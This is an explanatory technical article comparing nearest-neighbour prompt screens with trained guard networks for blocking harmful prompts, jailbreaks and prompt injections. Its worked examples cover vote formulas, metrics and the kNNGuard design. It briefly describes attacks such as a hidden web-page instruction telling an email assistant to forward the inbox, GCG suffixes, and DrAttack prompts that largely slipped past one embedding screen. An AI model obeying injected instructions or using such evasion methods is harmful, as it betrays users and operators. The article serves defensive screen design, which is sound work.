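# Nearest-neighbour screening of harmful prompts, compared with end-to-end guard networks

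## What a prompt screen decides, and two ways to build one

A prompt screen is a program that examines a request to a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, before the model answers. Requests that pass go on to the model, and the rest are refused without the model processing them. Some operators also hold doubtful requests for review by a person or by a slower, more careful program. An operator can screen the model's answers too, but screening the prompt adds little delay and lets the user see the answer as the model writes it. For that reason, *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on input screens.

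Engineers build prompt screens in two main ways. A stepped design uses an encoder with frozen weights to turn the prompt into a list of numbers, then applies a separate rule, such as a comparison with stored, labelled prompts. An end-to-end guard is a single network trained as a whole to map the prompt's text to a verdict.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Most people who ask this want to avoid an accident, and a few may want to cause one. Blocking the question denies the first group an answer. Letting it through may help the second, although the model behind the screen has its own training and may refuse. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, defines an attack on a screened model as successful only if the screen lets the prompt through and the model then produces harmful content. A miss by the screen therefore does harm only some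 of the time, whereas a wrongful block always denies someone an answer.

### Three targets

Researchers use "harmful prompt" for at least three things, and they often mix them in one test.

Harmful subject matter is about a prompt's topic, such as violence, self-harm or poisons, while a jailbreak is about its wording. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack meant to get around restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusals. Prompt injection is about whose instructions the model follows. In direct injection, the user writes instructions that compete with those of the application's designer. In indirect injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the model will process, possibly without the user's knowledge.

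A direct request for help with a poisoning has a harmful subject but is not a jailbreak. Putting the same request in a role-play to get past the model's refusal makes it a jailbreak as well. A hidden instruction in a web page for an email assistant to forward the inbox is a prompt injection, and its wording may be ordinary.

The terms have also shifted. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about these attacks, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He faulted an earlier edition of NIST's report *Adversarial Machine Learning* for treating jailbreaks as a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition puts jailbreaks and direct prompt injection under a wider heading, "direct prompting attacks".

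Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a small guard network, labels each prompt "benign" or "malicious", and the second label covers both jailbreaks and injections without distinguishing them. According to the model card of the smaller version, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the label reflects only an intent to override instructions, whether or not the prompt is harmful. The screen should therefore label the blunt request for help with a poisoning "benign", which would be correct for this screen.

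Test data have the same problem. Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, call their stored examples jailbreak prompts, but they took them from a dataset of prompt injections and tested the screen partly on Aegis 2.0, a collection about harmful subjects. A low score on Aegis 2.0 may reflect this mismatch as much as the method. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Risks of Jev*, kept the targets apart by asking separate yes-or-no questions about injection, jailbreaks and harmful content. They put these questions to Jev, a model from TypeSafe that returns typed answers with probabilities instead of running text. But their question about harmful content concerned a model's responses, so it provides no evidence about prompts.

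### Vectors, neighbours and guard networks

An encoder turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called the text's embedding. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (Ronchetti, 2026) uses a small sentence encoder, taken from an earlier screen, that produces 384 numbers, while the main encoder of Alanova and colleagues produces 1,024. An encoder learns to place texts of similar meaning close together during its original training on large amounts of general text.

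Engineers usually scale every embedding to length one, so that only its direction counts. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which describes a screen built on such embeddings, explains that the verdict then depends more on similarity of meaning than on the length of the prompt. For two vectors of length one, the cosine similarity is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the cleaning-products question has the embedding (1, 0) and a stored prompt has (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, and their distance is 0.2.

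The stored prompts, with their labels and vectors, form the example bank. In a k-nearest-neighbour vote (kNN), the k closest examples settle the verdict. Take k = 3, and suppose that the closest example to the cleaning-products question is harmless, at distance 0.1, while the next two are harmful, at 0.2 and 0.3. A plain count gives two votes to one for harmful. Ronchetti describes a weighted vote, in which each neighbour counts in proportion to one divided by its distance:

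score = (sum of the weights of the harmful neighbours) ÷ (sum of all k weights)

The weights here are 10, 5 and 3.33, so the score is 8.33 ÷ 18.33, or about 0.45. With a blocking threshold of 0.5, the weighted vote lets the question through, but the plain count blocks it. Alanova and colleagues use a simpler rule. Their bank holds only unsafe prompts, and the screen blocks a request if its similarity to the closest one reaches the threshold, which they set at 0.66 for use across languages. Their screen would block the question in this example because the harmful neighbour has a similarity of 0.8. The harmless neighbour is closer, but it would not be in the bank.

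A guard network takes in text and returns a label or a probability, without using a bank of stored examples. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, is an early model of this type. For the cleaning-products question, a guard might return a 30 per cent probability of harm, but nobody could trace that figure to particular examples, because the training examples affect the output only through the network's weights.

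### Where the training error goes

The verdict on a prompt x can be written as g(f(x)), where f is the encoder and g is the rule applied to its output. This describes both designs, since a guard network also forms vectors in its inner layers and derives its verdict from them. The designs differ in which part labelled prompts can change.

In a stepped design, f stays fixed. Engineers can add or delete examples, or fit a small classifier to serve as g, but the embedding of the cleaning-products question stays the same. End-to-end training carries the error from each wrong verdict on a training prompt back through the layers and adjusts f and g together, so the embedding changes too.

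This matters most where a general measure of similarity is wrong for screening. An encoder may place the cautious question about cleaning products very close to a request for help with a poisoning, because both concern household chemicals and fumes. With a frozen encoder that distance is fixed, so the engineer has to store more examples of each kind in that neighbourhood or fit a finer boundary. End-to-end training can push the two prompts apart, but it can also go wrong in ways that a frozen encoder cannot. For instance, the network may learn from a narrow set of training prompts to treat any mention of bleach as a sign of harm.

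For frozen embeddings to work, *Reflex-Guard* requires the average embedding of harmful prompts to be more than some minimum distance from that of harmless ones. This is doubtful as a general rule, because two groups with well-separated averages can still overlap heavily. A neighbour vote can also succeed where the averages coincide, provided that each harmful prompt has other harmful prompts around it. *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks* (2024) gives further reason for doubt. The researchers plotted embeddings of malicious and benign prompts and saw no clear straight-line separation, but still obtained a usable classifier from them.

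A model's size and architecture do not determine which design a screen has. BERT, a widely used text-encoding network, can serve as a frozen encoder, but *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trained it to produce the features and the verdict together, and compared it with pairs of a separate feature extractor and classifier. Llama Prompt Guard 2 is an end-to-end guard with as few as 22 million weights. kNNGuard, which Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan introduced in *kNNGuard* (2026), is a stepped design, although Ronchetti tested it with models of about four billion weights. It runs its neighbour vote partly on hidden activations, which are vectors from the inner layers of an ordinary language model, and it counts as stepped because nobody adjusts that model's weights to the safety labels.

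### The designs in between

Several designs lie between the plain vote and the fully trained guard.

| Design | Have safety labels shaped the vectors? | What a new labelled prompt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour vote | No | The bank, at once |
| Trained head on frozen embeddings | No | The head, after a quick refit |
| Tuned encoder with a separate classifier | Yes, in an earlier round of training | The bank or the head; the encoder only if engineers tune it again |
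| Retrieval-fed guard | Usually, since the guard has its own safety training | The examples that the guard receives along with the prompt |
| Fully trained guard | Yes | The network's weights, after more training |

A trained head is a small classifier on top of frozen vectors. The 2024 work on prompt injection used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and Peng and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which draws one flat boundary through the embedding space. Much of the published evidence on "embedding classifiers" concerns trained heads. It bears only indirectly on neighbour voting, because a head learns general boundaries from all its examples, while voting uses only the few nearest to the prompt. In practice, the two approaches overlap a little. kNNGuard involves no gradient training, but as Ronchetti describes it, the screen uses the labels in its bank to work out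 which layers of the model best separate the two classes, and gives those layers more weight.

Engineers tune an encoder by training it on safety labels, typically so that prompts with the same label move closer together. They then freeze it and add a vote or a head. In use, this is a stepped design, but its vectors reflect the safety labels as well as general similarity.

The retrieval-fed guard is the hardest design to place on a single scale, because it combines a trained representation with an editable bank of examples. In one of the defences that Peng and colleagues tried, the system looks up the five stored attacks most similar to the incoming prompt and shows them to a guard network, which then judges the prompt. Class-RAG is another guard of this type. Adding an example to the bank can change the guard's verdict at once, without any change to the network's weights.

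A cascade is a sequence of complete classifiers, each able to classify an input on its own. Wang and colleagues mention a case in which other researchers used Jev as a first judge of model responses, accepted its confident judgments and sent the uncertain ones to stronger models. The stepped designs here are not cascades, because the encoder doesn't classify prompts and every prompt goes through both the encoder and the rule. kNNGuard is not a cascade either, because it computes one score from hidden activations and another from a sentence encoder for every prompt, and then combines them. An engineer can still put a whole stepped screen into a cascade as a first stage that takes little compute.

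### Measures and criteria

In a test of 1,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, a screen might block 80 of the harmful prompts and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful prompts it blocks, would be 80 per cent. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it blocks, would be 5 per cent. Its precision, the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, would be 80 of 125, or 64 per cent. F1 combines precision and recall in a single figure, twice their product divided by their sum, and would be 0.71.

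F1 depends on how common harmful prompts are. If the same screen receives 10,000 prompts, again with 100 harmful ones, it blocks 495 harmless prompts at the same false positive rate. Precision drops to 14 per cent and F1 to 0.24. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare between tests with different proportions of harmful prompts, and a screen will score higher on a balanced test set than on mostly harmless traffic.

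All these figures assume a fixed threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Ronchetti reports AUROC to avoid choosing a threshold. However, AUROC includes thresholds that no operator would use in a service, so Alanova and colleagues also report recall at a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent. AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, gives more weight to false alarms when harmful prompts are rare. Its chance level is roughly the share of harmful prompts in the test, which is 0.1 in the first example above and 0.01 in the second.

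Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that still obtain harmful output, so it measures the screen and the model together. It varies with the model behind the screen and with who or what judges the output; Peng and colleagues used another language model as the judge. The rate also depends on which prompts are counted. If 20 of 100 attacks work on an unscreened model, and a screen then stops 80 attacks including 10 of those 20, the rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent of all attempts. Alanova and colleagues count only the prompts that pass the screen, so their rate would rise to 50 per cent, because 10 of the 20 remaining attacks succeed. They advise readers to look at the absolute number of successful attacks.

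The choice between the designs depends on accuracy, as these measures define it, and on speed, update effort and performance on new attacks. Speed is the delay that the screen adds to every request, including harmless ones, and it depends heavily on whether the operator must run a second large model. Update effort is the work required when the policy changes or a new attack is discovered. As Ronchetti notes, the operator of a fine-tuned guard has to collect new training data and train again, while Abdelfattah and colleagues need only edit the labelled bank. To measure performance on new attacks, Peng and colleagues run separate tests on new prompts that follow a strategy the screen has already seen and on variants of that strategy it has not seen.

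## Building a nearest-neighbour screen

A nearest-neighbour screen needs a bank of labelled prompts. The engineer writes a policy, collects examples, removes duplicates, encodes and normalises the rest, and builds a search index. For each new request, the screen encodes the text the same way, retrieves the k closest examples, weights their votes, compares the score with a threshold and logs the neighbours. In kNNGuard, Abdelfattah and colleagues also apply these steps to hidden activations, but the examples below use text embeddings.

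### From a policy to a set of examples

The policy comes first because someone has to label every example, and without written rules two people will label borderline prompts differently. A policy on household chemicals, for example, might block requests for help in harming someone with fumes and allow questions about avoiding the fumes. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a moderation system built at Meta, reports that labellers often disagree even with written rules.

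Harmful prompts are easy to find because researchers publish large sets of them. *Reflex-Guard* drew 13,000 from a collection of 160,583. Its harmless prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to an assistant. General requests alone make a weak bank for a neighbour vote, because most of them concern subjects that no harmful prompt covers. The most useful harmless examples are close to the harmful ones, such as a parent's question about a child who has swallowed bleach.

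Public collections contain many near copies, often one attack template with small changes. If the bank holds five copies of a prompt and k is 5, a single labelling decision determines every verdict in that neighbourhood. A common test for near copies is Jaccard similarity, the number of text fragments two prompts share divided by the number of distinct fragments across both. *Reflex-Guard* used MinHash, a fast way to estimate this figure, with a cut-off of 0.85, which reduced one set of 1,000 jailbreaks to 968.

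Alanova and colleagues started with 15,237 prompts labelled unsafe in a public dataset. They dropped duplicates, very short prompts and malformed entries, then ran two guard networks on the rest and kept the 13,811 that at least one guard flagged as unsafe. This check removes some labelling errors, but it also discards any harmful prompt that both guards miss, which a neighbour screen could usefully catch.

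Duplicates can also inflate test results, because the screen gets credit for recognising prompts it has already stored. Ronchetti therefore removes any test prompt that matches a bank prompt exactly or shares its first 200 characters.

### Encoding, normalising and indexing

The encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each. In *Reflex-Guard* the embedding is the average of these vectors, so one dangerous sentence in a long, otherwise harmless prompt may have little effect on it. Encoders also have a maximum input length. The sentence encoder in kNNGuard uses only the first 256 tokens, or roughly 200 English words.

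Normalising means dividing every number in a vector by the vector's length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). For vectors of length one, the square of the straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so both measures put the neighbours in the same order, although they give those neighbours different weights in the vote. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation between the two distances in a screen built only from harmless prompts.

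The index stores the vectors in a form that the screen can search. The simplest index is a table, and the screen compares the request with every row. Each row also needs the prompt's text and label, so that a reviewer can see what the request matched. Chen and colleagues add a short explanation of each label, written by a language model. All the vectors must come from the same encoder, because distances between the outputs of different encoders have no meaning. An engineer who changes the encoder has to encode the whole bank again.

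### The vote

In the weighted vote, each neighbour's weight is 1 divided by its cosine distance, and the score is the harmful neighbours' share of the total weight. Take the cleaning-products question again, this time with k = 5 and these neighbours:

| Label of the neighbour | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.10 | 10 |
| Harmless | 0.20 | 5 |
| Harmful | 0.25 | 4 |
| Harmless | 0.40 | 2.5 |
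| Harmless | 0.50 | 2 |

Three of the five neighbours are harmless, so a plain majority lets the question through. The weighted vote gives more influence to the closest example, which is harmful. The harmful weights add up to 14 and all the weights to 23.5, so the score is 14 ÷ 23.5, or 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the screen blocks the question. (In practice the engineer sets the threshold on separate labelled prompts.)

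A reviewer can correct this wrongful block by adding a similar question to the bank and labelling it harmless. If the new question lies at distance 0.08 from the original, its weight is 12.5. Since k is still 5, the neighbour at 0.50 drops out, and the total weight becomes 34. The score falls to 14 ÷ 34, or 0.41, so the screen lets the original question through, with no training needed. The same edit would also let through a harmful request with the same neighbours at the same distances, and a mislabelled example can shift a score just as far in the wrong direction.

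The choice of distance measure can also reverse the verdict. With straight-line distances instead of cosine distances, the five original weights become 2.24, 1.58, 1.41, 1.12 and 1.00, and the score is 0.497, just under the threshold. This happens because straight-line distance gives the closest neighbour less relative weight. An engineer who changes the measure therefore has to set the threshold again.

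If a request exactly matches a stored prompt, the distance is zero and the formula divides by zero. One fix is to set a minimum distance. With a minimum of 0.001, the stored prompt gets a weight of 1,000 and practically decides the vote alone, which is usually what the engineer wants.

Finally, the screen logs the score, the threshold and the neighbours with their labels and distances. A reviewer looking into the block at 0.60 can check whether the two harmful examples behind it have the correct labels. The log contains everything that enters the score, but it doesn't show why the encoder placed those prompts close together. The reviewer can only guess at that from the texts.

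### The number of neighbours and the balance of classes

With k = 1, a single mislabelled example can decide a verdict. A larger k averages out such errors, but it brings in more distant prompts, which may have little to do with the request. *Exploring Parkinson's Diagnosis Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2026), which applies the same method to medicine, describes this trade-off and reports choosing k = 11 after repeated trials. Cross-validation is a more systematic way to choose. The engineer sets aside part of the bank, classifies it with the rest, repeats this with other parts, and picks the k that gives the fewest errors. *Combining gravitational wave search pipelines to find subthreshold signals in GWTC-5.0* (2026) used cross-validation to choose k = 19. Neither number carries over to prompts, because the best k depends on the data.

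The choice of k also depends on how many examples of each kind of harm the bank holds. kNNGuard uses k = 13 with 50 harmful and 50 harmless examples. If those 50 harmful examples covered ten kinds of harm equally, a request of one kind would have at most five neighbours of its own kind, and at least eight votes would come from harmless examples or other kinds of harm. In an unweighted count, those eight could outvote the five. Weighting votes by distance helps if the five are much closer to the request.

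Without weights, k also limits how finely an engineer can set the threshold. Five neighbours allow only six scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For this reason, the physicists left kNN out of an analysis that needed finely ranked scores. *Reflex-Guard* used the software library scikit-learn to test kNN with k = 5 and a threshold of 0.25. If it kept the library's default of unweighted votes, any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.4 would block the same prompts, those with at least two harmful neighbours out of five.

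Class balance matters because the larger class supplies more of the neighbours. kNNGuard's bank has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, and *Reflex-Guard* reduced the number of harmful training prompts to match its 13,000 harmless ones. But equal totals can hide an imbalance on a particular subject. If a bank has 500 harmful prompts about chemicals and only five harmless ones, the screen will block most questions about chemicals, however many harmless prompts the bank has about other subjects.

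Chen and colleagues avoid this at the retrieval stage. For each request, they fetch the two nearest harmful examples and the two nearest harmless ones, and pass all four to a guard network. A plain count over such a set would always tie, but the weighted score would still work because it would compare how close each class's examples are to the request.

Another option is to weight the classes. When Peng and colleagues fitted their logistic regression, they gave each harmless prompt five times the weight of an attack. The same factor would raise the harmless weight in the first five-neighbour vote above from 9.5 to 47.5 and lower the score from 0.60 to 0.23. Like a higher threshold, this weighting reduces wrongful blocks but increases misses.

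### Banks with only one class

If the bank holds only harmful examples, the weighted formula is useless because every neighbour is harmful and the score is always 1. The screen has to use similarity itself as the score. Alanova and colleagues use the prompt's similarity to its closest match.

Similarity depends heavily on subject. A harmless question about bleach might have a similarity of 0.8 to a stored harmful request, while a harmful request with unusual wording reaches only 0.7. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request also blocks the harmless question. Adding more harmful examples can't fix this, because a new example can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it. A bank that also stores harmless examples can avoid the problem, because a nearby harmless example counts against blocking.

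Alanova and colleagues used a test of English prompt injections to measure the effect of bank size. Going from a quarter of their bank to the full bank raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 94.8 to 98.1 per cent, but it also raised the share of harmless prompts blocked from 63.2 to 80.1 per cent.

A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms, but the share of harmful prompts it still catches depends on the attacks. At a false positive rate of about 1 per cent, the full bank caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful prompts in a test made up largely of standard attack templates, but 3.3 per cent of those in Aegis 2.0, which is much more varied. A bank of this kind is good at recognising new copies of known attacks. Alanova and colleagues didn't test a bank with both harmful and harmless examples, so their results don't show how much the harmless ones would have helped.

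Ganguly and colleagues instead use a reference set of about 40,000 harmless prompts, and their screen flags prompts that look unlike them. The engineer doesn't have to collect attacks, but the method relies on harmful prompts looking different from harmless ones. It may miss a harmful request written in everyday language on a subject that the harmless examples cover well.

### Choosing representative examples

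A large collection usually contains many prompts with the same meaning, even after duplicates are removed. Clustering reduces it to a smaller set. In k-means, the usual method, the engineer chooses a number of clusters (unrelated to the k in the nearest-neighbour vote) and the program places that many centres among the embeddings. It assigns each prompt to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The engineer then keeps only the prompt closest to each centre.

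Chen and colleagues applied this to a training set of 61,128 prompts, each assigned to a concept. For each concept, they grouped the harmless prompts into seven clusters and the harmful prompts into another seven, then kept the central example of each cluster. The resulting bank had 3,484 harmless and 3,566 harmful examples, about 12 per cent of the training set. Because every concept gets the same number of clusters, a concept with thousands of prompts contributes about as many examples as one with a few dozen.

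Central examples are typical of their clusters, though, so keeping only those removes borderline prompts first. The vote is hardest on these prompts, which lie where harmful and harmless prompts meet. Clustering can also remove rare prompts. For a second bank, built from other datasets, Chen and colleagues discarded every cluster with only one prompt, which removes any kind of harm that appears only once. An engineer who clusters a bank should probably put known borderline cases back by hand.

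They also measured how much performance drops when the bank shrinks. Their main test used prompts for image generators, some disguised by deliberate misspellings and similar changes. With only the original bank, the average AUPRC was 0.235. Adding all 1,691 examples of the second bank raised it to 0.677, and adding a version reduced to 212 examples by clustering raised it to 0.501. The smaller version gave about 60 per cent of the gain with an eighth of the examples. The system tested was a retrieval-fed guard, whose network has its own safety training. A plain vote relies only on the bank, so it could lose more when the bank shrinks.

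### Class averages and trained boundaries

With only one cluster per class, clustering reduces each class to a single average, called a centroid. A centroid screen compares the request with one or two centroids instead of searching for neighbours, so it is tiny and fast. It works well if each class forms one compact group.

Harmful prompts generally don't form a single cluster, so comparing a new prompt with their average embedding, or centroid, can misclassify it. For example, two harmful prompts on different subjects might have embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a harmless prompt (0.71, 0.71). The harmful centroid is (0.5, 0.5), which points in the same direction as the harmless prompt, so by cosine similarity the harmless prompt is closer to it than either harmful prompt is. A neighbour vote handles this case if the bank has examples of all three kinds of prompt.

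A centroid can also be a poor reference point for harmless prompts. Ganguly and colleagues ranked 10,000 harmless texts and 2,000 toxic ones by straight-line distance from the harmless average, which gave an AUROC of only 0.733. Most of the harmless embeddings formed a hollow shell around their average, so even typical ones were some distance from it. Mahalanobis distance, which corrects for how widely the harmless data spread in each direction, raised the AUROC to 0.944 on the same texts.

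A trained boundary is the other simple alternative. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the embedding by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability. A linear support vector machine (SVM) also draws a flat boundary, but places it to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. In the small example above, a straight line can separate the harmless prompt from the two harmful ones, because the harmless prompt's two numbers add up to 1.42 and each harmful prompt's add up to 1. A trained boundary lacks the vote's direct link between example and verdict, because a new example is only one of thousands in the next refit.

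*Reflex-Guard* compared kNN with trained heads on identical embeddings:

| Rule | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNN, k = 5 | 86.0% | 96.3% | 0.969 |
| Logistic regression | 94.7% | 93.6% | 0.984 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.9% | 95.2% | 0.990 |

Part of the gap in recall comes from the threshold, because kNN also raised fewer false alarms for each harmful prompt it caught. But its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also lower. The ranking of the rules is more trustworthy than the absolute scores, since the rules were all tested on the same data. *Reflex-Guard* describes that data inconsistently, stating in one place that the harmful test prompts came from sources absent from the training data, and in another that the test data followed the same distribution as the training data.

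For centroids against trained boundaries, there is a comparison from a different kind of screen. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, wanted to keep irrelevant questions away from a Japanese chatbot about export controls. They had 86 genuine questions, written by an expert. The centroid screen averaged their embeddings and refused any prompt that was too far from the average. The linear SVM learned from the same 86 questions and 86 irrelevant ones. To test the screens, the researchers took irrelevant prompts, added between one and five random export-control terms to each, and counted the refusals. These are the results on the larger of two test sets, with 336 prompts:

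| Encoder | Centroid, one term | Centroid, five terms | SVM, one term | SVM, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual Gemma 2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
| Multilingual E5 | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |
| Japanese BERT | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| Sentence-BERT | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.6% |

The centroid clearly refused more prompts than the SVM with the Gemma 2 encoder, but the SVM refused more with each of the other four encoders on this test set, at every number of added terms. Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the centroid resists added keywords better, but the choice of encoder mattered at least as much as the choice of rule. A screen that refused everything would score 100 per cent in every column, and the researchers, who used all 86 genuine questions to build the screens, didn't report how many genuine questions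 either screen would refuse.

The experiment tested the screens on relevance, not harm. They were supposed to refuse a question about ADHD because it has nothing to do with export controls. A question about how to evade export controls would be on topic and might well pass. The result is therefore of little help in deciding whether a centroid could replace a vote in a screen for harmful prompts.

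### Storage and search

At four bytes per number, an embedding of 384 numbers takes 1,536 bytes, so a bank of 100,000 prompts takes about 154 MB and fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. An exact search multiplies each of the request's 384 numbers by the matching number in every stored vector, which is 38.4 million multiplications per request. A modern processor can do this in milliseconds. With an encoder that produces 1,024 numbers, the same bank needs about 410 MB and 102 million multiplications.

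Most of the banks described here are much smaller. kNNGuard's 100 examples require 38,400 multiplications for the text embeddings, and the 13,811 longer vectors of Alanova and colleagues require about 14 million. The search software can still add a delay. In *Reflex-Guard*, the median request took 71.8 milliseconds with kNN and 40.9 with logistic regression, and the encoder took about 35 milliseconds in both cases. With 26,000 training prompts, the search needed only about 10 million multiplications, so most of the extra 31 milliseconds was probably overhead in a general-purpose library. Chen and colleagues use Faiss, a library made for this type of search. Rzepka and colleagues say such libraries can search thousands of embeddings in less than a millisecond, but they report no timings of their own.

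Exact search becomes hard to run when the bank holds millions of prompts or requests arrive very fast. Ten million prompts would need 15.4 GB and 3.84 billion multiplications per request. Even with 100,000 prompts, a service that receives 1,000 requests a second would need 38.4 billion multiplications a second. At these scales, engineers use approximate search. One common method divides the bank into clusters in advance and searches only the clusters whose centres are closest to the request.

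Approximate search can miss a true neighbour that lies just across the border of a cluster. This hardly matters for a search engine, where the next result is usually almost as good, but one close neighbour can decide a weighted vote. If the search missed the harmless example at distance 0.08 in the cleaning-products case, the score would go back to 0.60 and the screen would block the question again, even though the reviewer had corrected the bank. If it missed the harmful example at distance 0.10 in the original vote, the score would fall below 0.4, whatever its replacement's label.

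An engineer can measure how often approximate search changes the verdict by rerunning a sample of logged requests with exact search. Keeping recent corrections in a small separate table, and searching that table exactly for every request, ensures that the search doesn't miss them. A thousand corrections add only 384,000 multiplications per request.

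## Choosing what to compare: text embeddings or a model's internal activations

The choice of vector limits what a neighbour vote can detect, because the vote uses only the distances between vectors. If two prompts have the same vector, they get the same score whatever the engineer chooses for k, the weights and the threshold.

*Reflex-Guard* shows how large the effect can be. Its trained head on text embeddings gave an average harm probability of 0.79 to GCG attacks, which add a machine-generated string of characters to a plainly worded harmful request. DrAttack prompts, which break a request into innocent-looking parts, averaged 0.05, so at most a tenth of them can have scored 0.5 or more. A nearest-neighbour vote on the same embeddings would probably miss these prompts too, unless the bank held other DrAttack prompts, because most of their neighbours would be harmless.

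### Sentence encoders and hidden activations

Engineers train a sentence encoder on pairs of related texts, such as a question and its paraphrase, so that their embeddings lie close together. This works well for search, but it also places prompts on the same subject close together even when their purposes differ. Abdelfattah and colleagues point out that a prompt injection can look much like a normal instruction.

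Hidden activations are the vectors a language model computes for each token of a prompt at each of its dozens of layers. In most chat models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt. The model starts its answer from that vector. If the model has had instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches it to follow requests and refuse harmful ones, the last token's vector should contain much of the information that determines whether it will answer or refuse.

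Chrabąszcz, Wójcik and colleagues (2025), in *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, tested this with Mistral 7B, an open language model. They trained a small network to recognise harmful prompts from the last layer's vector for the last token. It caught 87 per cent of the harmful prompts in the test part of WildJailbreak, a collection in which many requests are disguised using jailbreak techniques, and correctly classed 99 per cent of a set of exam questions as harmless. Llama Guard did equally well on the exam questions but caught only 56 per cent of the harmful prompts. The small network had an advantage because it was trained on the training part of the same collection. But Mistral itself, with no training on these data and only an instruction to classify each prompt, caught 84 per cent.

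The same Mistral model gave unsafe answers to about half of the WildJailbreak prompts when it had to respond to them. Its activations therefore contain information about harm that its answers often don't reflect, and a screen can use that information. Chrabąszcz and colleagues also found that simple classifiers worked nearly as well on any layer from about the middle onwards, so a screen could stop there and save roughly half the computation.

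The clearest contrast between the two kinds of vector comes from a task other than detecting harm. Ronchetti ran neighbour votes on HaluBench, a set of passages, questions and answers, to decide whether each passage supports its answer. On short inputs, the vote on activations reached an AUROC of 0.995 with one language model and 0.992 with another. The vote on sentence embeddings scored between 0.513 and 0.523, which is practically chance. Supported and unsupported answers concern the same subject and use nearly the same words, so a sentence encoder places them together. The language model compares the answer with the passage as it processes them, so its activations can reflect whether the two agree.

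To compare activations, the operator needs access to a language model's internals, which commercial services rarely give, and has to run that model on every prompt. As with any encoder, changing the model means encoding the whole bank again.

### kNNGuard step by step

kNNGuard, the screen that Abdelfattah and colleagues introduced in July 2026, combines a vote on activations with a vote on text embeddings. Ronchetti restates its formulas and settings. The bank has 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts, and building it takes under ten seconds.

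Before passing a prompt to the language model, the screen can add an instruction to classify allowed inputs as on-topic and rejected ones as off-topic. It collects the model's activations when the model is about to answer this yes-or-no question, without having it write the answer. Abdelfattah and colleagues found that allowed and rejected inputs were further apart in activations collected with this instruction than in ordinary sentence embeddings.

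The screen takes the last token's vector h from nine layers, evenly spaced through the model. In both models that Ronchetti tested, each vector has 2,560 numbers. Some of these positions have much larger values than others and would dominate any distance, so the screen standardises each position separately:

z = (h − μ) ÷ σ

Here μ is the average of the values at that position over all 100 bank prompts, and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of spread. The screen then scales z to length one. It treats a new prompt the same way, using the bank's μ and σ.

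The method scores each layer ℓ separately, using the 13 bank examples nearest to the new prompt by cosine distance at that layer. With the usual inverse-distance weights, the layer's score s(ℓ) is the rejected examples' share of the total weight.

Layers differ in how well they separate the classes, and the screen measures this on the bank with the Fisher ratio:

J(ℓ) = ‖m₁ − m₀‖² ÷ (v₁ + v₀)

The top line is the squared distance between the average rejected vector m₁ and the average allowed vector m₀. In the bottom line, v₁ and v₀ are the average squared distances of each class's examples from their own average. J is large when the classes lie far apart and each is compact. The weight of a layer, and the score of the whole activation branch, are:

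α(ℓ) = exp(J(ℓ)) ÷ (sum of exp(J) over the nine layers)

s(act) = sum of α(ℓ) × s(ℓ) over the nine layers

Suppose there were only two layers, with J = 1.5 and J = 0.5. Their weights would be 0.73 and 0.27. If a prompt scored 0.9 and 0.4 on these layers, its activation score would be 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.4, or about 0.77.

The embedding branch is an ordinary neighbour vote. A small sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns the same bank prompts into vectors, without the added instruction, and the weighted vote gives a score s(emb). To combine the branches, the screen treats a score's distance from 0.5 as its confidence:

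c = |s − 0.5|

If the two confidences differ by more than 0.1, the more confident branch decides alone. Otherwise the result is an average weighted by confidence:

s = (c(act) × s(act) + c(emb) × s(emb)) ÷ (c(act) + c(emb))

With an activation score of 0.30 and an embedding score of 0.75, the confidences are 0.20 and 0.25, and the combined score is 0.55. With an activation score of 0.05 and an embedding score of 0.80, the confidences are 0.45 and 0.30, so only the activation score is used and the final score is 0.05. This rule can fail because a score far from 0.5 means only that the neighbours agree, and they can agree on the wrong answer. A branch that often makes this mistake will override a better one.

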